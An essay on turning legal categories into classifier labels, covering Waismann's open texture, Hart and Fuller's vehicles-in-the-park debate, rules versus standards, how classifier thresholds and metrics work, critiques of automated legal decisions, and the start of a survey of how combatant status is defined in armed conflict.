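# Legal concepts as classifier labels in targeting, content moderation and disability benefits

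## Open texture, thick concepts and what a classifier needs

Legal categories are classes of people, acts and things to which the law attaches consequences. In an armed conflict, opposing forces may generally attack a combatant at any time, but a civilian only while that civilian takes a direct part in hostilities. A platform removes a post because it is hate speech. A benefits agency pays a claimant because she is disabled. Soldiers, moderators, doctors and judges once made these classifications unaided, but armed forces, platforms and agencies now give part of the work to classifiers. These systems assign a case to a category using learned patterns, fixed scoring rules or a written policy.

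Two features of legal categories make them hard to use as classifier labels. However carefully lawmakers define a category, cases can arise that the definition does not settle. Philosophers call this open texture. Many legal categories are also thick concepts, meaning that they describe and evaluate at once. For example, calling speech hateful both describes and condemns it. A classifier needs observable or recorded information, so someone has to state in observable terms what "hateful" or "disabled" will mean. Philosophers of language and law were debating much of this by the 1950s, using cats, gold and a public park as examples.

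### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945 while attacking a crude form of the view that a statement means whatever would verify it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) sets out his opening example. Someone says there is a cat next door, then goes to look, strokes it and makes it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Neither past use of the word "cat" nor any further fact about the animal settles whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. A term has open texture if such a case is possible, even if none ever occurs.

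This happens because people define a concept by distinguishing it from the alternatives they have met, such as gold from its alloys, and stop once the definition serves their needs. The concept's boundaries in other directions remain undefined. Waismann imagined a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new sort of radiation. He denied that any definition could ensure that "every nook and cranny is blocked against entry of doubt".

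Gold was perhaps a poor example of open texture. Many philosophers now hold that natural-kind words refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so chemists can settle unusual cases by atomic number. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, also objects that Waismann conflates points about meaning with points about knowledge. Neither objection has much force against the open texture of legal categories. Shapiro and Roberts find open texture intuitively right for words such as "car" and "house", and laboratory work cannot settle what counts as a vehicle, let alone a combatant.

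### Four cases at the park gate

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) gave lawyers their standard example, a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle. People could not communicate with general words without such standard instances, which Hart called the core of the rule's meaning. Around the core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, such as a bicycle, which has wheels and carries a person but has no engine. Deduction cannot settle whether the rule covers a bicycle, because the doubt concerns the premise that a bicycle is a vehicle. In such a case, Hart wrote, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". His classifier was a human official, who has to take responsibility for the choice and makes it with some idea of what the law ought to be.

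Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that the example of vehicles in the park almost certainly comes from a criminal case, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). The conviction depended on whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a statute about moving stolen vehicles across state lines, and the Supreme Court held that it was not.

Hart took up the phrase "open texture" three years later, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and gave two reasons why drafters cannot avoid it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their own aims are partly unsettled. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of motorists, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, since nobody thought of the toy. Once the toy arrives, someone has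 to choose, and the choice makes the council's aim a little more definite.

An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but if its driver may cross the grass to reach a collapsed jogger, Hart's rule must have an exception that nobody wrote down. *No Vehicles in the Park* (Schlag 1999) lists the ambulance, the pushchair and the wheelchair among the many variations that later writers have tried on the rule. Lawyers call a rule defeasible when it holds by default but is open to exceptions that no one can list in full beforehand. Hart thought legal rules were commonly defeasible but still binding. He wrote, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." His example was a promise to visit a friend, which is binding even though it gives way if somebody falls dangerously ill.

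Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, disputes that law must always be defeasible, meaning open to exceptions that no one listed in advance. He treats defeasibility as a contingent feature of certain rules in certain legal systems. A system could tell its officials to apply the words as they stand, even if that meant fining the ambulance driver. If he is right, a programmer who leaves out open-ended exceptions has chosen one kind of legal system over another, probably without anyone voting on it, rather than misunderstood what law is. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate legal texts into a notation that allows exceptions, but someone must still think of an exception before it can be included.

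The war memorial example comes from Lon Fuller, Hart's critic at Harvard. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) supposed that local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other residents think it an eyesore and cite the rule. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra without asking what the rule is for. On his account, even the car is an easy case only because it must stay out whether the council wanted quiet or the safety of people strolling.

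Schauer thinks that Fuller saw a real problem but explained it badly. Fuller's example of patriots who want to put a truck in the park as a war memorial is difficult only because a truck *is* a vehicle. If they had proposed a bed of poppies, nobody would have cited the rule against vehicles. Words therefore carry some meaning apart from the rule's purpose, and the question is what officials should do when the plain meaning gives a foolish result. Schauer also notes that a truck bolted to a plinth may have stopped being a vehicle, which makes the example less clear. He prefers another of Fuller's cases, in which a statute fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could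 fine the man with the blanket and free the passenger while remaining faithful to the law. A perfect detector of physiological sleep would flag the passenger and clear the man with the blanket.

Schauer's argument about language seems stronger, which is a problem for automation. More careful wording can resolve the bicycle case, but it does little for the ambulance and passenger cases, where the word clearly applies.

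### Vagueness, ambiguity and other neighbours

Writers also use "open texture" for several other kinds of unclearness. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart himself did this, because Waismann meant the possibility of doubt in concepts that are clear at present, whereas Hart's cases look more like ordinary vagueness in the law. The argument has some merit. Any drafter could have foreseen the bicycle and added a line to settle whether the rule covers it, which she could not do for a doubt she did not foresee.

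A vague word has a blurred boundary along some scale. A tyre goes bald gradually, and no single lost shred of rubber makes it bald. Lawmakers can remove this vagueness by fixing a number, as British law does with a minimum tread of 1.6 millimetres for cars. But a word can have open texture even when it is not vague. Shapiro and Roberts take the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word was not vague, and family courts applied it for centuries with little trouble about what it meant. Then medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up, and the word did not determine which of them was the mother.

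Ambiguity is simpler. An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings. A provision that lets a regulator "sanction" a practice might let it approve the practice or punish it, and the surrounding text usually shows which. Delegated discretion, by contrast, is a gap that lawmakers leave on purpose. Hart's example is a statute that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leaves an administrative body to decide what is fair for that industry, after an inquiry and argument on both sides. Unlike a park-keeper unsure whether a scooter counts as a vehicle, the body has authority to decide.

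The philosopher W.B. Gallie described essentially contested concepts in 1956. Such a concept credits something with a valued achievement that has several parts, and people who fully understand the concept still dispute its proper use because they weigh the parts differently. "Democratic society" in the European Convention on Human Rights is a fair legal example. Even when a case raises nothing new, two judges who agree on every fact about a ban on a demonstration may disagree on whether it was necessary in such a society, because one gives more weight to public participation and the other to order under law.

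The term "thick concepts" comes from Bernard Williams, who discussed treachery, brutality and courage in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Such concepts both describe and evaluate. The same Convention forbids "degrading" treatment, and a court that calls a strip search degrading reports the exposure and humiliation and also condemns the search. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can separate the description from the evaluation and apply it alone. The dispute matters for classifiers because they would need that descriptive part. The park rule is an easier case of open texture and a poor guide here, because calling something a vehicle neither praises nor blames it.

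### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can choose how much to settle in advance. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour with a law that tells drivers to drive safely. The speed limit is a rule, because the legal result follows from facts that lawmakers can specify beforehand. "Drive safely" is a standard, which someone must apply by weighing the circumstances of each case. Hart's example of a standard was due care in negligence law. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is usually careful and takes little effort, but the delay could be fatal if a passenger is bleeding to death. Hart thought rules work well for conduct such as killing, where very few circumstances would change anyone's mind. Standards suit areas where the relevant circumstances are many and unpredictable, but people may learn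 what the law required of them only afterwards, from a court.

Rules also have borderline cases. Guitton and colleagues cite a Swiss case in which a driver unbuckled and rebuckled his seat belt while stopped at a red light. The Federal Supreme Court held that he had done so "while driving". They also describe a Texan driver, 34 weeks pregnant, who was ticketed for using a lane reserved for cars with at least two occupants. She argued that her unborn child counted as an occupant because the US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The abortion decision gave her an argument about how the traffic rule applied, even though the rule's wording had not changed.

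People turning a statute into software want to know beforehand which words will cause this sort of trouble. Guitton and colleagues tested whether people can agree on which words those are. They paired twenty law students at Maastricht University and gave each pair a little over 5,000 words from four European texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its companion directive on law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Students listed every open-textured term they found and rated how open each was on a five-point scale. To identify the terms, they used four questions, such as whether a word covers a broad range of meanings or carries a value. Each student then saw the terms that only their partner had listed and decided which to accept.

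Working alone, the students barely agreed. Average agreement across the ten pairs was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts chance matches and reaches 1 when agreement is complete. After they saw each other's terms, it rose to 0.70, and the agreed list grew from 106 terms to 465. To check whether students had simply accepted their partners' terms without judging them, the researchers compared the reasons students gave for flagging words in each round. The proportions were much the same, which is some reassurance, though a compliant student could have produced the same pattern. The higher agreement is best taken as evidence that trained readers accept a doubt once a colleague points it out. An engineer encoding a statute alone is in the same position as the students before they saw each other's terms.

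Guitton and colleagues also defined "open texture" very broadly, to include vagueness, ambiguity and contested concepts, so both "month", which may have 28 days or 31, and "human dignity" qualify. On that definition, the students' final list included terms from 65.9 per cent of all clauses in the four texts, which the researchers had picked because they expected many such words. The experiment concerned which words raise doubts rather than how to resolve those doubts, so two students could both flag "degrading" and still disagree about whether any given strip search was degrading.

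### Three kinds of classifier

A learned classifier starts from cases that people have already labelled. For a rule banning vehicles from a park, workers might label ten thousand photographs from the gate "vehicle" or "not a vehicle". Training adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible, and the finished model gives each new photograph a score. This process doesn't require a definition of "vehicle". Hart discussed a human example of learning from cases, in which a father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to watch how it is done. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or how fast he moves, and he manages because he has some idea of what adults care about. A statistical model relies on regularities in its examples, so if every car in the photographs happened to be on tarmac and every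 pushchair on grass, the model may end up sorting by surface.

Fixed scoring needs no examples. An agency writes a questionnaire, assigns points to the answers and adds them up. Suppose the council gives four points for a motor, three for a weight above fifty kilograms and two for carrying a person, and refuses entry to anything that scores six or more. A car scores nine and is refused. A child's electric car with the child in it scores six and is also refused, while a horse-drawn cart scores five and is admitted. An advantage of this method is that anyone can check the arithmetic and see where the council went wrong. Some disability assessments take this form.

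A language model can instead take the rule, any guidance the council has written, and a description or picture of the case, and return a label, often with reasons. The council can change its policy by editing the text. How the model applies "vehicle" still depends on its training, the guidance and whoever described the case.

### From legal concept to action

With any classifier, people make a series of choices that connect the words of the law to what happens to a person. An operational definition restates the concept in terms of what an observer could record. A proxy is an observable feature that stands in for the relevant legal fact. A label is the category recorded for a case, either in the training data or as the system's output. A threshold is the score above which the institution acts. For a camera at the park gate that feeds a learned classifier, the sequence might run as follows.

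| Step | At the park gate | What people settle there |
|---|---|---|
| Legal concept | "Vehicle", in the council's rule | Some things must stay out, for quiet or for safety |
| Operational definition | "A motorised conveyance with wheels" | Bicycles may enter; electric wheelchairs may not, unless someone adds an exception |
| Proxy | Outline and speed in the camera image | Which visible features stand in for a motor that the camera cannot record |
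| Label | "Vehicle" or "not a vehicle" on past images | How workers mark the doubtful pictures |
| Score | 0.83 for a new image | Which examples and which training method set the scale |
| Threshold | 0.80 | How many wrongful stops the council will accept to catch one more car |
| Action | A barrier, a fine or a message to a warden | What it costs the person, and whether anyone looks first |

The order can vary. With a questionnaire, the score comes from the points and the label comes last, but a language model may go from description to label with no visible score.

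The operational definition determines whether the bicycle is allowed in, perhaps months before any cyclist arrives, and nobody at the gate has occasion to reconsider it. The ambulance gets a score close to 1. Better cameras and more training data only make the system more certain to stop it, so it can get through only if the definition includes an exception or a person at the last step lets it in. The truck, once on its pedestal, never passes the gate again, so it sets off no alarm. Fuller's patriots wanted that outcome, but it comes about without anyone involved considering what the rule is for.

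At best, a score of 0.83 estimates how likely the workers would have been to mark such an image "vehicle", not how likely it is that the law covers the object. For a case in the penumbra, where an official still has to make the choice, there may be no settled legal answer to which a probability could be assigned.

Engineers' standard measures for judging a classifier include precision, recall and the false positive rate. Suppose 1,000 things pass the gate in a day, and 100 of them are vehicles under the council's definition. The system stops 120 things, of which 90 are vehicles. Precision is the share of stopped things that were vehicles, here 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. Recall is the share of vehicles that the system stopped, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of non-vehicles that it stopped, here 30 out of 900, or about 3 per cent. When the thing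 sought is rare, precision can be poor even if the false positive rate is low. In a quieter park, with 10 vehicles among the 1,000, the same recall and false positive rate would mean 9 correct stops and 33 wrong ones, a precision of about 21 per cent. Moving the threshold to reduce wrong stops usually means missing more vehicles, and moving it to miss fewer vehicles usually means more wrong stops.

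All of these figures compare the system with the ground truth, the labels that its testers treat as correct. Suppose 50 of the 900 non-vehicles in the busy park were bicycles, and the system let them all through. If the council then decides that bicycles are vehicles, the day's count of vehicles rises from 100 to 150, and recall falls from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, even though the camera, model and pictures haven't changed.

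## The argument that fixing a concept in advance loses something

When the park council decides that bicycles are vehicles, its engineers can relabel the pictures and retrain the camera. Critics of automated legal decisions argue that this approach won't work for some legal concepts, because no set of choices made beforehand can replace what an official does when faced with an actual case.

1. Some legal concepts get part of their content only when someone applies them to a case.
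2. A label fixes its content before the case arrives.
3. The part that the label leaves out matters to whether the decision is lawful or just.
4. So the label cannot stand in for the concept.

*Law and Language*, legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses an English case in which part of the meaning of a plain word, "vehicle", was settled only when courts had to apply it. In *Garner v Burr* (1951), a statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it along a road behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed their decision because Parliament had meant to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels could damage. Everyone involved spoke good English and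 knew what a chicken coop was, but to apply the word they had to weigh Parliament's purpose against the principle that courts should convict people only of what a statute clearly forbids. If an engineer had labelled chicken coops "not a vehicle" in 1949, the appeal would have made those labels wrong.

The argument covers only concepts and cases for which all three premises hold. Even then, a label that cannot replace a decision may be a useful prompt for the person making it.

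### Five possible losses

Critics have several losses in mind, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Suppose a housing association's tenancy agreement forbids "unreasonable noise". Tired of hearing complaints, the association puts sensors in the corridors and buys software that marks each night's recording as reasonable or unreasonable. It sends an eviction notice after three nights marked unreasonable.

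One possible loss is authority. The software counts anything above 60 decibels for ten minutes after 11 p.m. as unreasonable, a figure that the supplier's engineer took from an earlier job for a hotel chain. The figure may be sensible, but the housing association's board never discussed it, and nobody with the power to decide what tenants owe each other chose it. Philosophers who defend the "principled vagueness" of law call this the authority problem, which arises when people with no authority to interpret the law decide what its categories mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similar shift when people use language models to settle the meaning of disputed words. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue to comply with a ban on library books that depict "sex acts". Legislators had chosen the phrase, but the output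 of a company's model determined which books it covered, including borderline ones such as the Bible. The housing association could repair this loss by having its board debate and adopt a figure, though that figure could still be a bad one.

Then a tenant installs computers that mine cryptocurrency, and their 45-decibel hum keeps the people upstairs awake all night. The hum can count as "unreasonable noise", but it doesn't break the 60-decibel rule. Defenders of principled vagueness call this the openness problem, because a concept with no vagueness left cannot adapt to moral and social change. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) quotes a related observation by Reuben Binns, who studies algorithmic decisions, that a new precedent can supersede an old one for all later cases, whereas one new example may hardly change a trained model. This contrast is a little unfair to engineers, who could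 lower the threshold in an afternoon, long before any appeal court sat. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the association's reports never include a hum below the threshold.

A rule fixed in advance can give the wrong result in exceptional cases, as with the ambulance at the park gate. A tenant who shouts and hammers on doors for twelve minutes at midnight because the building is on fire is well over the noise limit, but no sane landlord would evict her for it. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, points out that computer code leaves no gap between making a rule and applying it, so the programmer has to foresee every scenario. If the programmer misses one, people need a way to appeal on grounds such as good faith or unacceptable consequences, and Hildebrandt observes that this brings back the vagueness the code was supposed to remove.

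Sometimes the rule has the right exception, but the data lack the fact that would trigger it. The sensor records singing at 70 decibels until one in the morning, but not that the singers were holding a wake or that the tenant had invited every neighbour. The association may have a written exception for gatherings that the neighbours accept, but the software has no field for acceptance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a real example from Blank and Osofsky's study of the US tax authority's online assistant. Taxpayers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary", and have to fit unusual circumstances into one answer or the other. They may find out later that the courts disagree with the result. More data can reduce this loss, but recording facts like the wake would mean collecting a good deal of information about the tenants' lives.

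The last loss is the affected person's ability to contest the reasons for a decision. A violinist who works evenings practises for an hour after 11 p.m. and receives a letter reporting three breaches. She wants to argue that an hour's practice is reasonable in a building full of shift workers, but the appeals officer can check only whether the sensor was working. Hildebrandt's research project, COHUBICOL, treats this as the central loss. According to COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, law is an argumentative practice rather than an application of logic or statistics, and a norm that nobody can contest in court is not a legal norm but "discipline, management or administration". Hildebrandt traces the ability to contest a norm to open texture. Because people can read a word such as "reasonable" in more than one way, a tenant can challenge her landlord's reading, and a court that settles the dispute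 has to give reasons for the reading it chooses. On this view, the association wrongs the violinist even if a fair hearing would also have gone against her, so better accuracy would not remove the wrong.

### Whether the law ever runs out

Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends formalism, by which he means the view that the law directs the judge to one outcome in all or nearly all cases. Most legal scholars accept that some cases have no answer until a judge supplies one. Capps is more confident that they have not worked through the philosophy their position depends on than that they are wrong. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court took the formalist view of statutes, holding that every statute has a single best meaning, so courts need not defer to a government agency's reading of an ambiguous one. The dissenting justices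 thought that Congress's instructions sometimes run out.

Part of Capps's case relies on epistemicism, the theory that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can know. If it is true, a worn tyre becomes bald with the loss of one particular shred of rubber, and a skateboard either is or is not a vehicle under Hart's rule before any judge considers it. He also discusses closure rules, which tell a judge what to do when the other rules give no answer. An example would be a rule that the accused goes free unless a statute clearly covers her conduct.

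If Capps is right, nobody adds content to a legal concept by applying it. But people may still *discover* part of its content only when they meet the case, so a weaker version of the premise survives. Capps says that the law directs a judge only if a competent judge can follow it to the answer. His counterexample is a rule that tells someone to guess which number a random-number generator has picked. The rule has one correct answer but does not direct anyone to it. People who write labels are worse placed than judges to find such answers, because they work months earlier and have to imagine the case, while a judge knows the facts and has heard both sides argue about them.

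The philosopher Scott Soames imagined two councils that ban vehicles from their parks in the same words, one to reduce pollution and the other to reduce crowding that has caused accidents. It seems that a judge should admit a skateboard to the first park and keep it out of the second, and that the councils chose a vague word partly so that she could. Soames thought epistemicists could not explain this, since on their theory the skateboard's status is already fixed. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, replies that a council's purpose may be one of the facts that fix the word's hidden boundary, so evidence about the purpose is also evidence about the skateboard's status. If Silk is right, lawmakers can use vague words to leave hard cases to later judges whichever theory of vagueness is true. A camera trained to recognise vehicles would give the skateboard the same score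 in both parks because it would not take the councils' purposes into account.

A more practical objection is that hard cases are uncommon. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes training legal AI on formally checked reasoning, argues that much legal practice is determinate once lawyers know the facts and how closely they resemble those of earlier cases. Even a balancing test can have parts a machine could check, such as whether the judge discussed every right affected. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) adds that precedents gradually fill in the meaning of open-textured words, so new cases become easier to classify.

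Both points reduce the number of cases to which the argument applies, though the parties often dispute how closely a case resembles earlier ones. A full definition doesn't end such disputes either. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* mentions that bees are sometimes legally fish. In 2022 a California court held that the state could protect bumblebees as endangered "fish" because its wildlife code defined fish to include invertebrates. The definition was decades old, but a court still had to decide whether it covered an insect that lives on land.

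### Precision as ordinary lawmaking

Legislatures and agencies routinely fix the content of rules in advance, often to everyone's benefit. Britain's Parliament set value added tax at 20 per cent, and Endicott sees good reasons not to let tax collectors charge more or less as they think best. He makes a similar point about Burr's chicken coop. If the magistrate fined Burr five shillings and the bailiff treated that figure as only one consideration in deciding how much to seize, the bailiff would be using more judgement, but Burr would lose the protection of a decision that a court had reached after hearing him. In American disability law, the Supreme Court let an agency settle a recurring question by general rule in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) but rejected a closed list of children's impairments in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990).

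So fixing content in advance cannot be a defect in itself, and critics have to explain what is different about a classifier. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a language model must often choose one reading to be useful, but they see three differences from a person or institution doing the same. Many people query the same model, so any tendency in its readings spreads widely. People are also more likely to treat its polished answer as final, whereas they might have argued with a colleague's. And institutions, unlike a model, usually settle meanings through known procedures, with named authors whose decisions people can appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn of lock-in. If social scientists let a model decide which posts are "toxic", its reading becomes part of the dataset, and later researchers may treat those labels as ground truth.

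These differences depend more on how an institution adopts and uses a definition than on when it does so. A housing association that published its noise limit, consulted tenants and heard appeals on the merits would avoid most of the criticism, even if a computer applied the limit. The criticism would apply in full to an association that used a secret checklist, even one on paper. The fire and the humming computers are harder problems, because even a carefully published limit would fail in those cases.

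Legislators also leave words open on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that an ambiguous text can win votes from people who each prefer a different reading, and that open wording can adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw. When a statute is vague because its supporters disagreed, an engineer who picks one reading decides a political question that the legislature avoided. The same paper notes that broad standards take a lot of work to interpret and are difficult to enforce. Agencies and legislatures respond by refining vague provisions, and courts sometimes strike them down.

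### Vagueness and police discretion

The part of a concept that a label leaves out may be worth losing. *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when police asked. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson, a Black man who liked to walk, about fifteen times under the law in less than two years. The Supreme Court struck it down because it let each officer decide what identification was good enough. *Vagueness Avoidance* (2024) cites the case for the American doctrine that a criminal law is void if it is too vague, and quotes scholars who think modern criminal codes have moved practical authority from legislatures to police and prosecutors.

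Leaving a concept open also lets someone other than the legislature decide what the law covers. In Lawson's case, a police officer on the street decided, and a fixed list of acceptable documents would have served Lawson better. Case-by-case judgement is slow and inconsistent too. Each hearing would take a morning, and two hearing officers might reach opposite conclusions about the same violinist.

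*Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* argues that a law telling people to act reasonably, rather than giving them a number, may show more respect for their intelligence, because it asks them to think about what they are doing. It also notes that people who have thought carefully may still find that the police apply "reasonably" differently.

### The legal singularity

The lawyers Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie take the case against uncertainty much further in their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). As Markou reconstructs it, they regard legal uncertainty as a main source of injustice, because powerful parties exploit it, ordinary people cannot afford advice about it, and results depend on money. They expect computation to remove the uncertainty until almost any legal question has an immediate and just answer, a state they call "functional completeness". As evidence that this is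 possible, they cite their own models, which predict the outcomes of one kind of US federal tax case with more than 90 per cent accuracy. These cases concern a doctrine that lets courts disregard transactions with no real purpose apart from saving tax.

Aidid and Alarie argue that critics who say computers miss something essential in legal reasoning are defending a complexity that benefits lawyers, while litigants have their liberty and property experimented with. They cite studies of misclassification in American federal courts as evidence that traditional reasoning produces predictable injustices, especially for women and people of colour. They add that computational law is built from established rules and established facts, like any other legal reasoning. Some critics object that prediction would undermine the rule of law, and they reply that most people already cannot find out what the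 law requires of them.

Markou accepts that law is slow, expensive and unequal, but he thinks prediction would only move discretion to the people who choose the features, training data and thresholds, and who handle the exceptions. The public can attend a trial but rarely has any say in a contract between a government department and a software supplier. He adds that the tax models learned from past judgments, so their accuracy measures how well they match past decisions. Judges also extend old categories to new facts, and sometimes break with precedent in doing so. According to slides from COHUBICOL, some gap between past cases and new ones is desirable in a democracy, and very accurate prediction could stifle the development of the law.

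Markou makes the larger claim that a fully predictive system would no longer be law, even if people still called it that. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished expectations that people revise when events disappoint them from those they keep. A weather forecaster corrects her model when a forecast fails, but a court still applies the rule against theft when somebody steals. Appeals, hearings and written reasons take time, which lets a legal system keep its rules while deciding whether to change them. Markou calls this "structured friction" and thinks that continuous prediction would destroy it. This part of the argument is only as strong as Luhmann's theory, and a tenant who has waited two years for a hearing may not value the friction. The point about discretion doesn't depend on the theory, since anyone can check it by asking who set the threshold.

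### Perfect law

Microdirectives, which the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett described in 2017, would avoid several of the losses by making law more precise than any legislature could. Lawmakers would set a goal, such as safe roads, and machines would turn it into an instruction for one person at one moment. Casey and Niblett give the example of a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Such a limit takes in far more context than a road sign and changes with conditions, so the objection that a label fixes content long before the case applies much less to it.

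Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, thinks that perfect law of this kind is a false ideal even if the machines work. If everyone has a different speed limit, only the state knows all the limits. Drivers, who each know only their own, could no longer compare their treatment or put themselves in each other's place, and Günther fears that solidarity between citizens would break down. He also expects people who only ever follow precise instructions to lose the habit of moral judgement, and with it the ability to criticise the law. The worry about comparison seems stronger, since it follows from the design, whereas the loss of judgement is a psychological prediction that would need evidence from people who have lived with such systems. Günther treats the matter as one of degree, and sees little reason to object to a car that won't start for a drunk driver or to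 software that helps a judge assess negligence.

Endicott objects to the ideal of precision because some conduct, such as careless driving, takes too many forms for any single measurement to serve the law's purpose. If Parliament defined carelessness as driving within ten metres of the car in front, it would convict a careful driver when another car had just pulled in too close ahead of him, and acquit a man who read his post while driving on an empty road. The definition would make it easier to know who had broken the law, but it would be arbitrary. Endicott argues that precision can make law arbitrary in this way and vagueness can let officials act arbitrarily, so lawmakers have to compare the two risks for the conduct in question.

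### What the argument needs in a given field

Whether the argument holds for combatants, hate speech or disability therefore depends on facts about each field. Critics would need to find cases that competent people could not settle from the written definition, or would settle wrongly by following it, and show that such cases are common or serious enough to matter. They would also need to show that the label determines the outcome in practice. If an official reads the file and often departs from the label, the concept's meaning is still open when the case arrives.

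Critics must then connect the missing part to something the person was owed. In the housing example, the tenant who raised the alarm about the fire might have been owed a different result, and the violinist an answer to her argument. A researcher could test for different results by giving a hundred old noise complaints a full hearing and counting how often the outcome differed from the software's. That count couldn't settle the violinist's claim, which would need a legal or moral argument that tenants are entitled to a hearing.

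A classifier should be compared with the officials who would otherwise decide, under their usual time pressure. If the association's staff used to evict tenants on the third complaint without asking about wakes or fires, the tenants have lost little because of the sensors.

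## Combatant: from legal status to predicted membership

A state at war puts its soldiers in uniform, so the enemy can usually tell who is a combatant without knowing much about the person. Members of an armed group often hide their membership, so an army fighting the group has to infer who belongs to it. A classifier can make that inference for millions of people at once.

### Status in wars between states

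Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention (1949) lists the people whom a state must treat as prisoners of war if it captures them. They include members of the enemy's armed forces, as well as members of militias and resistance movements on the enemy's side that have a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carry arms openly and follow the laws of war. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I (1977) directly defines combatants as members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. Those armed forces are all the organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the Protocol, though both accept parts of it as customary law.

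Combatants have a right to fight, so a state that captures one cannot try him for killing its soldiers in battle. In return, enemy forces may attack him at any time. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) gives soldiers who are asleep or standing in a mess line as examples of people who may be attacked. An army cook is a combatant even if he has never fired a shot, so an attacker does not have to establish what he is doing at the time.

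### Membership in an armed group

*Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) explains that no equivalent status exists in a war between a state and a non-state group. Governments have never agreed to create one, because they would have to stop prosecuting rebels for killing soldiers. The treaties for these wars protect civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. If that were the only rule, a rebel commander would be safe from attack whenever he went home for the night, while his men could still attack sleeping government soldiers.

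The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states therefore accept that members of a group's fighting forces lose protection for as long as they belong. But Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group* points out that armed groups have no equivalent of the domestic law that makes someone a soldier. Gaggioli (2018), in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, separates the question of what counts as an organised armed group from that of how an attacker should decide who is in it.

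The ICRC answers the second question with the test of continuous combat function. Its online casebook defines a member as someone whose continuous function involves preparing, carrying out or commanding operations that amount to direct participation in hostilities. Melzer (2009) developed the test in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* after a six-year consultation with experts. Someone the group has recruited, trained and armed to fight meets the test before their first attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not, unless they also have a combat role.

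The United States uses a broader test. The Department of Defense allows attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile group, whether or not that person fights. It reasons that the group's hostile intent can be imputed to its members and that the group can assign any of them to combat at any time. Evidence of formal membership includes a rank, an oath or a name on a membership list. Since groups conceal such things, its manual also lists signs such as entering a safe house or travelling with members in remote areas. A person can be a functional member by following the group's directions or by doing work like that of a state's combat or support troops. The test excludes people who merely sympathise with the group.

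Israel also uses membership as its test. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group, "like the Hamas' military wing", is a lawful target.

### Five people the tests treat differently

| Person | Continuous combat function | US membership test |
|---|---|---|
| Cook for the group's fighters | Civilian, unless he also has a combat role | Probably a member, since armies have cooks too |
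| Recruiter | Civilian, unless he also helps to prepare or command operations | Probably a member, if he works under the group's direction |
| Police officer in territory the group governs | Civilian, unless he also has a combat role | Depends on whether he is integrated into the armed group |
| Fighter who has left | Civilian once he has given up the function for good | Open to attack until he has clearly cut the tie |
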